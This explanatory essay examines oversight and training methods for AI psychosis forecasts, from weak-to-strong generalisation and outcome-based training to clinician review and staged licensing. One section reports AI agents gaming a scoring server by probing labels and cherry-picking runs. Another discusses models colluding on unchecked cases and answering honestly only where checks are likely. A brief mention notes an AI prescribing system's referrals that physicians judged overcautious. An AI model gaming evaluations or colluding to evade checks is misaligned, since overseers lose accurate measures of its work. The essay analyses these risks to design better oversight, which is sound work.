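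Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, repeated testing exposes errors that reviewers miss. They think AI safety cannot rely on this, because people might discover an error only after releasing a dangerous system. A psychosis clinic can compare a model's forecasts with outcomes and correct the model before anyone acts on its forecasts. Once the model is in use, its errors may seriously harm some patients, but the clinic can still correct it. The clinic therefore comes closer to meeting Buhl and colleagues' condition that the setting can tolerate some errors. Training a model on outcomes also does less to reinforce errors that psychiatrists overlook than training it on their approval does.

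The argument still applies where outcomes are slow, disputed or affected by treatment. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing has corrected errors less well in psychology than in physics because psychological hypotheses are harder to verify, and psychiatry has a similar difficulty. A forecast of what would happen without treatment is especially hard to correct if the clinic treats nearly everyone. New or rare combinations of markers are also a problem because few earlier patients show how the markers overlap.

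The greatest risk comes from a general-purpose language model that reads the 19-year-old's notes and writes a persuasive case for a 60% forecast. If nobody has tested the model's forecasts against outcomes, a psychiatrist could confirm every sentence of that case and still not know whether it counts one cause three times. It would be safer for a critic to help the psychiatrist check the facts in the notes, and for a statistical model fitted to outcomes to combine those facts into a forecast. The statistical model could use only the markers earlier researchers recorded, so it would miss anything new the language model had found.

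## Training on questions with answers and trusting the rest

Debate and amplification are meant to make hard questions easier to check. The main alternative is to train or test a model on questions that people can answer, then rely on it for the ones they can't. A clinic that wants two-year psychosis forecasts might train a model on psychiatrists' guesses, on clear-cut cases or on outcomes after ten weeks. Each choice requires a different assumption about what the model will learn.

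### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can become better than the weak supervisor that trains it. A small model stood in for people and a large one for a future superhuman system:

1. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples, mistakes included.
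2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score was the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

In PRONIA, clinicians had a balanced accuracy of about 73%, and the stacked model, trained on real outcomes, reached 83%. If the same kind of model, trained only on the clinicians' guesses, reached 78%, its PGR would be (78 − 73) / (83 − 73) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as a model trained on real outcomes.

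On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. It recovered little of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task close to the one companies use to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

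A student model can outperform its teacher if it already has the right concept and needs the labels only to identify it. Suppose a pattern in the records of 1,000 high-risk patients separates the 200 who will develop psychosis from the rest. Psychiatrists flag 60% of the patients with the pattern and 15% of those without it, and their mistakes are otherwise random. A model that learns to predict these flags will give patients with the pattern a 60% chance of being flagged and the others a 15% chance. It will therefore rank every future case above every other patient, even though 200 of its 1,000 training labels were wrong.

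However, if the psychiatrists always overlook quiet, withdrawn patients, the model will learn to overlook them too. This breaks the assumption that the teacher's errors are random. PRONIA's clinicians were too optimistic as a group, and a model can copy that pattern.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may also be more prone to imitation than the models in their experiments, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well. A language model trained on many clinical notes may learn to predict what a psychiatrist would write more easily than what will happen to the patient. The earlier training data for the models in the experiments also included examples of people doing the test tasks well, which may have made the right concept unusually easy to draw out, whereas few texts show anyone forecasting psychosis well.

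### AI agents that optimised the measure

Later work has greatly raised PGR on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using labels from a model an eighth its size. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

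The agents' methods did not all work on other tasks or models. The best one also helped with checking maths and code, but another helped with maths and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their company's own training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's judgements.

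The agents also cheated. A server held the correct answers and returned only a PGR, but the agents could submit as often as they liked. They sometimes changed a single answer and watched whether the PGR rose to work out the correct label. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. The researchers had predicted none of this, and they acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test set part of the development process. The 0.97 may therefore be too high.

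The same trick would work on the 200 patients whose data AMP SCZ has reserved for testing. If a custodian returned a Brier score after every submission, a developer could change one patient's forecast at a time and learn who had become psychotic. This is another reason to score each frozen model only once.

### Clear-cut cases and the model's own knowledge

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on easy cases with reliable labels, in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Wen and colleagues set up their coding task this way, training on easier problems and using harder ones for a second test. Some methods succeeded on the harder problems for the wrong reason. The agents had noticed that certain AI models wrote correct solutions more often, which was true at both levels of difficulty. A good score on hard cases therefore does not prove that a model has learned the intended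 skill.

A psychosis model might be trained on patients who crossed the threshold within weeks and patients whose symptoms soon disappeared, on the assumption that the same signs predict what happens in difficult cases. But, as with short forecasts, the model may learn little more than to spot patients already close to the threshold. It would then not help predict which patients will cross the threshold in a group who all score 3 out of 6.

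The mix of patients would also distort the forecasts. If half the clear-cut cases became psychotic, compared with 20% of ordinary high-risk patients, the odds in training were four times too high. A forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5) should then be lowered to 27% (odds of 0.375). A clinic can make this correction only if it knows the true rate among its patients and if the signs mean the same thing in both groups.

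Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out a model's knowledge without any labels. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's internal activity for a signal that reversed when the two chatbot answers swapped places, as a signal for "the first answer is better" should. The search did not show which end of the signal meant "better", so the method used the weak model's labels to determine that.

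A clinic could look for a signal in the model that gives opposite answers to "this patient will become psychotic" and "this patient will stay well", on the assumption that the most consistent signal tracks the truth. But a signal for whether the patient looks ill today would also pass this test, and the model may have no knowledge of the patient's future. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey the related practice of rewarding a model for its own certainty or for agreement among its answers. They warn that the less such rewards depend on independent evidence, the more vulnerable they are to miscalibration, shared errors and cheating.

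Ten-week outcomes are at least facts about patients. Bowkis and colleagues would call them a "training proxy" and two-year prognosis the "true task". Training this way assumes that doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task. That assumption fails if the two outcomes have different causes. Remission after ten weeks may depend mainly on how a patient responds to the first drug, while the outcome after two years may also depend on whether the patient keeps taking it, uses cannabis or loses a job. The ten-week studies described earlier also followed people who already had psychosis, so a model trained on them would have to make predictions for a different kind of patient as well as over a longer period.

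### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting world events is the closest available test of this approach. Nobody knows the answer when a model makes its forecast, but thousands of questions are resolved every month. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the basic method. The model reads a question, gives a probability and receives the negative of its Brier score as a reward, so it gets the highest average reward by giving its actual estimate. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to better forecasts.

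Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used AI to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with known answers. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these questions and tested it on events from later months. The model matched much larger commercial models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is evidence that some of what a model learns from resolved questions carries over to others. Psychosis researchers have far less to train on, since the largest pooled data set has 359 transitions.

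A model can learn from the same outcome several times. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search the news and forecast the same event on several dates before it was resolved, then scored every forecast against the result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On new events, the model's top answer was correct on 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores are high because they add up the errors on every possible answer; spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771.) A clinic could similarly score forecasts from the first visit, the second month and the sixth month against one patient's outcome. But repeated forecasts do not add patients, so PRONIA would still have only 26 transitions.

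The details of training can distort the probabilities, particularly for an uncommon outcome such as psychosis. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer a question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. It then divides by the spread of the rewards. Ye and colleagues show that, for a large group of answers, this division moves the target from the true probability q of each outcome to

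target for outcome k ∝ q(k) / spread of rewards when k happens

Suppose a patient's true risk of psychosis is 20% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 20%. Under the Brier score, small differences between forecasts change the reward about four times as much if psychosis follows as if it does not. Dividing the rewards by their spread shrinks the first effect about four times as much as the second. This shifts the target to odds of 0.2/4 to 0.8/1, a risk of about 6%, so the model would learn to understate the danger. Leaving out the division avoids this, and in Ye and colleagues' experiments it improved the probabilities while hardly changing how often the top answer was right.

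*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that too much training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even when the reward is sound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a model for a single result can teach it to rationalise that result. If the 19-year-old stays well, for example, training may reward whatever reasoning led to the lowest forecast, even if 60% was a fair estimate. These chance effects average out over a large number of cases.

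Developers can also train models on questions that are still open. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model made forecasts, received its reward when the answers came in, and improved over eight days of training. A psychosis model trained this way would receive each reward two years after its forecast.

### AI systems and expert forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions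 often concern one-off events, which are harder to predict by looking up past rates.

The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Their score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions.

A more direct comparison comes from Metaculus, where professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

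These results show that models can match experts on questions that no expert could answer with certainty at the time, but not that a model good at forecasting elections can forecast psychosis. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI progress as a field where forecasters' usual skill seems to fail. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it then solved one. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

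Alexander also distinguishes ordinary questions from conditional ones, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. A psychosis forecast for a patient who gets no treatment is conditional, so it may be harder for an AI than a forecast under usual care. The institute is studying such questions in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, which is impossible with a patient.

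### Whether short-term skill lasts

Benchmarks also favour questions with quick answers. A new system enters ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission, so its first scores come from events resolved within weeks. A clinic that used such a ranking to choose a model for a two-year forecast would be assuming that the best model over weeks is also the best over years.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found cases where the order reverses. They gave models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of forecasts at different distances into the future. They then correlated each model's accuracy with its general capability, measured by other benchmarks. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

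| Series | Shortest forecast | Longest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities in simulated Freeciv games | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| US measles cases before vaccination | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The more capable models detected that growth was accelerating and extrapolated it too far, so their high estimates were badly wrong when the growth stopped. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. On artificial series with steady growth before the crash, the more capable models did better.

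Yes-or-no questions hid the problem. On the Freeciv games, more capable models had better Brier scores while their numerical forecasts got worse, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gets the same penalty whether the error is small or enormous.

Transition to psychosis is a yes-or-no outcome, and its risk does not grow exponentially, so this particular failure may not occur. The reversal is still a reason not to choose a two-year model by its six-month results. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports a milder reversal. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on stock forecasts scored 56.4 on short horizons, while GLM-5.3, a larger model without that training, scored 48.9. On long horizons, GLM-5.3 scored higher, 57.4 to 52.3.

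Chandak and colleagues' training did make long-term forecasts more consistent with each other, but that does not show that they became more accurate.

### Markets and a few testable questions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2026 that developers could learn from the history of science, in which people have repeatedly found truths that nobody could confirm beforehand. Hubinger described four ways this happens and matched each to a way of training AI.

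| In science | In AI training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and practical results | Reward correct outcomes | Very important, but gives no reason to share discoveries |
| Peer review | Reward answers that a judge approves, including in debate | Sceptical, because researchers can learn to please reviewers |
| Long, honest work on a problem | Let a model think at length, then train it on what it finds | Promising, but hard to turn into a training procedure |
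| Markets | Train models to forecast, then reward ideas that change the forecasts | Promising and little explored |

According to Hubinger, markets provide signals about outcomes before the outcomes are known. An investor who believes in an invention will pay for it long before anyone knows whether it works, because the investor expects to profit from the result.

In a clinic, the investor would be a forecasting model trained on past patients. Suppose it gives the 19-year-old a 20% risk, then raises its estimate to 45% after a second model points out a change in the patient's speech. If 45% is correct, the new forecast lowers the expected Brier score by (0.45 − 0.20)², or 0.0625, and the second model can receive that amount as a reward the same day. But if the forecaster changes its estimates too readily, the second model is rewarded for being persuasive. The reward's reliability depends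 on the forecaster, which was trained on past outcomes that may not have included that kind of speech.

Hubinger's comparison drew objections. One reader argued that science depends mainly on choosing unusually honest people, and that its incentives tend to make them less honest. Another asked how outcomes or markets could help in philosophy, where few claims are ever tested.

A third reader, who designs markets for AI systems that do mathematics, offered a partial answer. If rewards never depend on the facts, the systems being rewarded can agree on a false account and support each other's claims. The reader hypothesized that a "trickle" of testable claims might be enough to break such agreements, but had not yet tested this, even on artificial data.

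The idea could help with the collusion described earlier, in which models agree to predict psychosis for everyone born in an odd-numbered month. Suppose each model gains one point for every unchecked patient on whom it colludes and loses L points for every checked patient. If outcomes are available for a share f of patients, collusion does not pay when

f × L > (1 − f) × 1

If outcomes are known for 10% of patients, the penalty must exceed nine points. The penalty works only if the models cannot tell which patients will be checked. They could easily recognize that a question about two-year outcomes will have an answer, while a question about what would have happened without treatment usually won't. They could then answer the first kind honestly and collude on the second.

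### Letting time play the expert

Resolved questions can also test the people and methods that oversee a model. Sandwiching needs someone who knows the right answer, usually an expert. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. The model cannot have learned the results in training and the overseers do not know them, but the organisers do, so they don't need an expert to supply the answers.

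A psychiatric version could use patients whose clinics recorded their two-year outcomes after the model's training ended. Psychiatrists who had never met these patients would read the records from each patient's first visit and forecast the outcome. They would then revise the forecast with the help of a debate, a critic or the model's own explanation, chosen at random. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show which kind of help improved them and whether a persuasive but mistaken model misled the psychiatrists.

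Such a test is feasible with existing patients. Suppose one method lowers psychiatrists' average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.14, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.15 across patients. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 7.85 × 0.15² / 0.02² = 440 patients. AMP SCZ has over 2,000 high-risk patients, although comparing several methods would take more than 440.

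Bowkis and colleagues note that using weaker models with earlier cutoffs would increase the number of usable cases, but an oversight method that works on an old model may fail on a new one that argues better. They also propose testing AI agents on forecasts of sets of related events, which would show whether the agents count overlapping evidence twice.

None of these tests removes a basic circularity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. They think researchers could solve this either by developing a theory good enough to predict when skill will carry over or by finding better ways to evaluate the task itself.

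For psychosis, researchers can fill in some of the missing evaluation by waiting. Once some two-year outcomes arrive, they can test the two-year forecasts of a model trained on six-month outcomes. But they can also train the next model directly on those two-year outcomes, and its ten-year forecasts would then be untested. Extrapolating from results on shorter forecasts would be risky, because in the measles data the more capable models had a clear lead at two weeks that had disappeared by eight weeks.

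## Acting before the answer is known

The 19-year-old's clinic cannot wait two years to learn whether 60% or 15% was the better forecast, but it may not need to know. Even a 15% risk may justify seeing the patient every month instead of every six months. However, the two forecasts may lead to opposite decisions about whether to start a drug with serious side effects.

### How high a risk justifies acting

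Suppose that acting on a patient who would otherwise become psychotic brings a benefit B, and acting on one who would have stayed well does a harm H. If the risk of psychosis is p, acting is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold is the probability above which acting is expected to do more good than harm. If the benefit of acting on a true case is nine times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest working out a doctor's threshold from the most biopsies they would do to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten has a threshold of 10%.

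A less effective treatment has a smaller B and therefore a higher threshold. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only when that risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. If a treatment prevents nothing, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so the treatment is not worth giving even when the forecast is perfect.

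A clinic can also use the threshold when it does not know whom to believe. Suppose it thinks the 19-year-old's risk is either the psychiatrist's 15% or the model's 60%, and w is the probability that the model is right. Its estimate of the risk is then 15% + 45% × w, which passes a 20% threshold once w exceeds about 11%, but passes a 50% threshold only once w exceeds 78%. The clinic could therefore offer a mild treatment even if it thinks the model is probably wrong, but would need good evidence of the model's accuracy before offering a risky one.

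### Which forecaster is better at a given threshold

Net benefit scores a forecaster by the decisions that follow from its forecasts. For N patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the number of correctly flagged cases that one false alarm offsets. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset one correctly flagged case. A net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to correctly flagging five of every 100 patients with no false alarms.

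The table applies this to PRONIA's counts. At 10%, for example, the clinical-neurocognitive model scores 22/246 − (73/246)/9 = 0.056.

| | True positives | False positives | Patients | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-neurocognitive model | 22 | 73 | 246 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| Clinicians | 16 | 33 | 244 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| Stacked model | 21 | 33 | 246 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
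| Act on everyone | 26 | 220 | 246 | 0.006 | −0.118 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 246 | 0 | 0 |

The clinical-neurocognitive model does better than the clinicians at a 10% threshold and worse at 20%, with the crossover at about 13%. Whether it "outperforms experts" therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, which is a value judgement that accuracy data cannot settle. The stacked model does better than the clinicians at both thresholds. At 50%, both models and the clinicians do worse than acting on no one, because each produced more false alarms than correct detections.

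These figures are rough. If the clinical-neurocognitive model had caught two fewer cases, the clinicians would have led at the 10% threshold as well. The table also uses the same set of warnings at every threshold, whereas Vickers and colleagues would flag only patients whose forecast reaches that threshold. With their method, the models might raise fewer false alarms at 20% and score better. Nobody can recalculate the clinicians' row this way, because the clinicians gave only yes-or-no answers.

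### Mild responses and antipsychotics

The same forecast can justify one response and not another. In *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information*, Osimo, Perry and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts which patients with a first psychotic episode will later need clozapine, a drug for illness that has resisted other treatments. They chose in advance a threshold of 10% for close monitoring and one of 50% for starting clozapine early. At the 10% threshold, the recalibrated model had a net benefit of about 0.02. *External validation and refinement of the Psychosis Polyrisk Score* considers an even milder response, offering people a full interview to see whether they are at high risk.

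When the response is mild enough, the clinic may hardly need a forecast. Suppose 20% of high-risk patients will become psychotic, and the clinical-neurocognitive model performs as it did in PRONIA's high-risk group, with a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 39.6%. At a 10% threshold, closely following only the flagged patients has a net benefit of 0.120, compared with 0.111 for closely following everyone. The model's advantage is worth about one case per 100 patients, and it would disappear if running the model took much staff time. Close follow-up is also easy to stop and produces new evidence about the patient, but it costs money and may bring some of the shame of a label.

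*Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk* included trials of antipsychotics and found no robust, lasting effect on transition to psychosis, so the threshold for using them as prevention may be close to 100%. German guidance, described in *The new S3 guideline on schizophrenia (living) 2025*, accordingly advises against offering them for prevention, but allows a low dose for a limited time if CBT is not enough and psychotic symptoms are getting worse. The European Psychiatric Association takes a similar position, according to *Antipsychotic Treatment in People at Clinical High Risk for Psychosis*, while Britain's NICE rules the drugs out for high-risk children and young people.

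These guidelines allow a drug only on the basis of symptoms that a clinician can see now, not a forecast. The German guideline also recommends offering CBT to everyone at raised risk, although its experts weakened that recommendation after a newer analysis found no significant added benefit. The 19-year-old should therefore get the same offer whether the forecast is 15% or 60%. The forecast would matter mainly if the clinic had too few therapy places.

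### Whether a reviewing clinician adds safety

Regulators usually want a person to check each output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the American FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, but argues that it depends on the fragile assumption that busy clinicians can reliably spot a complex system's errors.

Trials of doctors using language models give some reason for doubt. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises two randomised trials of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues and a study of a Google model by McDuff and colleagues.

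| Task | Physicians | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians, six cases (Goh, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing treatment and next steps, 92 physicians, five cases (Goh, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in a list of ten, 20 physicians, 302 cases (McDuff, 2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first trial, physicians had access to a model that scored 92% but gained almost nothing from it. In the second, physicians performed about as well as the model. All the cases were tidy written summaries, so the model had all the information the physicians had.

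A competent reviewer can make an accurate model's results worse. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients. A reviewer corrects six of its ten errors but also overturns nine of its 90 correct answers, which leaves 13 errors. If the model were right about only 70 patients, a reviewer with the same rates would correct 18 of its 30 errors and introduce seven, which leaves 19. Reviewers therefore need to be more selective about overturning answers when the model is more accurate.

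*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and colleagues that cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results significantly worse when the AI was better. The essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI companies, and most of its evidence comes from simulated cases.

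Reviewers may accept a wrong output because a machine produced it (automation bias), or reject good advice for the same reason (algorithm aversion). Emanuel and colleagues say that about 75% of studies on the topic found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check predictions, as happened to endoscopists who got used to AI help in finding growths in the bowel. Psychiatrists who forecast psychosis could miss this loss for years, because they wait so long to learn whether a forecast was right. A clinic can reduce the danger by having psychiatrists record their own forecast before they see the model's.

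This evidence does not resolve the question for psychosis, because adding a person does harm when the AI is clearly better, and nobody has shown that it is clearly better at this task. In PRONIA, clinicians' forecasts slightly improved the stacked model, but an algorithm decided how much weight to give them, which is different from letting clinicians overrule the model whenever they choose.

### Testing whether clinicians know something extra

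The case for keeping clinicians involved is that they may know things the model was never given. A psychiatrist may have noticed that the 19-year-old kept glancing at the door, or heard from a parent that the patient has stopped eating with the family. Clinicians can have such useful information even if their predictions are less accurate overall than the model's.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for it:

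1. Find pairs of patients who look identical, or nearly so, in the data available to the algorithm.
2. Count the errors in the expert's forecasts for these patients.
3. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two forecasts, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones.

If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded data, it should not matter which patient in a matched pair gets which forecast. If shuffling the forecasts within pairs nearly always adds errors, the expert is using information missing from the data, and no algorithm trained on those data could fully replace the expert.

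Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each decision to admit as a forecast that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. The doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99% for the doctors.

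The physicians seem to have used information that the score lacks, although the score could replace them if judged by accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. Chance would almost never produce such a split. The physicians may have asked about blood thinners, which the score ignores.

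For psychosis, the test needs forecasts that nobody acted on, because it assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome. It also needs pairs of closely matched patients, which are easy to find on the three measurements in Bonnett and colleagues' pooled model but not on the 141 variables in PRONIA's. In each informative pair, one patient must have become psychotic and the other not. PRONIA could supply at most 26 such pairs, and fewer because the clinicians' forecasts for the two patients must also differ. A positive result would show that psychiatrists have information that the model lacks, but they could still lose more than they gain by overruling it.

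The next step is to find out where human judgement helps. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah group cases that algorithms cannot tell apart, then use past outcomes to learn how much weight to give the expert in each group. They compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung on the same 148 X-rays (29.6%), and in this group the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients who did not have one, while missing 7% to 27% of those who did. The correct answers came from a vote of five other radiologists, so part of this advantage may be that radiologists tend to agree with each other.

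### When the model and the psychiatrist disagree

A clinic needs a rule for disagreements between psychiatrists and the model before they happen, because deciding case by case will tend to favour whoever argues best. Always following the model makes sense only if outcomes have shown that it is usually right in disputed cases, which overall accuracy does not establish. Letting psychiatrists override the model makes use of what they know and it doesn't, but also allows overrides based on habit or a dislike of relying on the model. If psychiatrists record a reason for each override, the clinic can later check which kinds of override were right.

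A third opinion helps if it brings new evidence. Another psychiatrist who reads the same notes, or another language model, may well repeat the same mistake. Someone who interviews the patient's parents is more useful, even if that person is no better at forecasting.

Gathering more data is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. PRONIA's brain-scan model had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 53.5%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of psychosis by 1.9 (0.880/0.465), and a negative result multiplies them by 0.22 (0.120/0.535).

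| Risk before the scan | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (psychiatrist) | 25% | 4% |
| 60% (model) | 74% | 25% |

Suppose the threshold for a course of therapy is 20%. A positive scan would change the decision if we start from the psychiatrist's estimate of 15%, but no result could change it if we start from the model's 60%, so the scan would be a waste. This assumes that the scan adds information that neither the psychiatrist nor the model has already used, and any overlap would make it less useful. Seeing the patient again in a month may be cheaper and more informative.

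Finally, a developer can have the model abstain from forecasting for patients unlike those it was built on, which passes the hardest cases back to people. For example, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions referred 28% of requests to a physician. The physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. A psychosis model might need to abstain more often, since it would be used for many patients with rare combinations of symptoms.

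### Permission in stages

Several proposals would give medical AI more authority only as evidence accumulates. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out four phases: tests of each component, silent deployment, a prospective study in which clinicians keep control, and monitoring in normal use. Passing one phase does not automatically lead to the next, and the AI can be suspended if clinicians repeatedly override it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) would not grant full autonomy even at its last stage.

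The most detailed plan, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, *JAMA*, April 2026), treats AI like a newly qualified doctor. A system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on the American medical licensing exams. Clinicians would then supervise it like a resident and review its cases. After that it would get a licence for a defined set of tasks in a defined setting, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would run the scheme. Bergman also explained the plan to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

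Utah already uses a form of staged permission. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies. One, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must check its first 250 cases in advance and agree with more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the fact, with a target of more than 99% agreement, before the state moves to random samples. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew an antipsychotic. But *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt to the Doctronic pilot.

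Agreement with physicians is a reasonable test for routine renewals, which physicians know how to judge. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare harms, since an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing among them. Agreement would be the wrong test for psychosis forecasts, because a model that corrected psychiatrists' mistakes would fail it.

Licensing exams would not help much either, since they do not measure how well a candidate forecasts. Clinics would need patient outcomes, and the proposed licences are too short to capture the most important ones. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would create a two-year provisional licence. When it expired, hardly any of the patients assessed under it would have been followed for two years. If clinics saw 700 high-risk patients a year, about 1,050 would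 have been followed for six months by then, with roughly 84 transitions among them. A regulator could use these six-month results to withdraw a bad model, and could make permission for two-year forecasts depend on later results.

### Who answers for an error found years later

Either estimate could lead the clinic to harm the 19-year-old. It might follow the psychiatrist's 15% and offer little help, and the patient might become psychotic 20 months later. Or it might follow the model's 60% and prescribe a drug that does lasting harm, and later evidence might show that the model exaggerated the risk. Toro-Tobon describes a similar problem for a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to needless and harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to do extra work to justify the decision, and could face a legal claim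 if the tool was right.

A November 2025 licensing proposal by Bressman and three colleagues, summarised by Penn LDI, would assign liability according to how autonomous a system is. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable when the system works under a restricted licence or performs high-risk tasks. As the system gained autonomy, liability would move to its developer. Under this rule, a psychiatrist who signs off a forecast would bear much of the liability for a model they have no way to check.

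Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, told Stanford Law School that courts have not settled who is liable for AI errors, mainly because few such claims have reached them. Utah's agreement with Legion leaves patients' legal remedies in place, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

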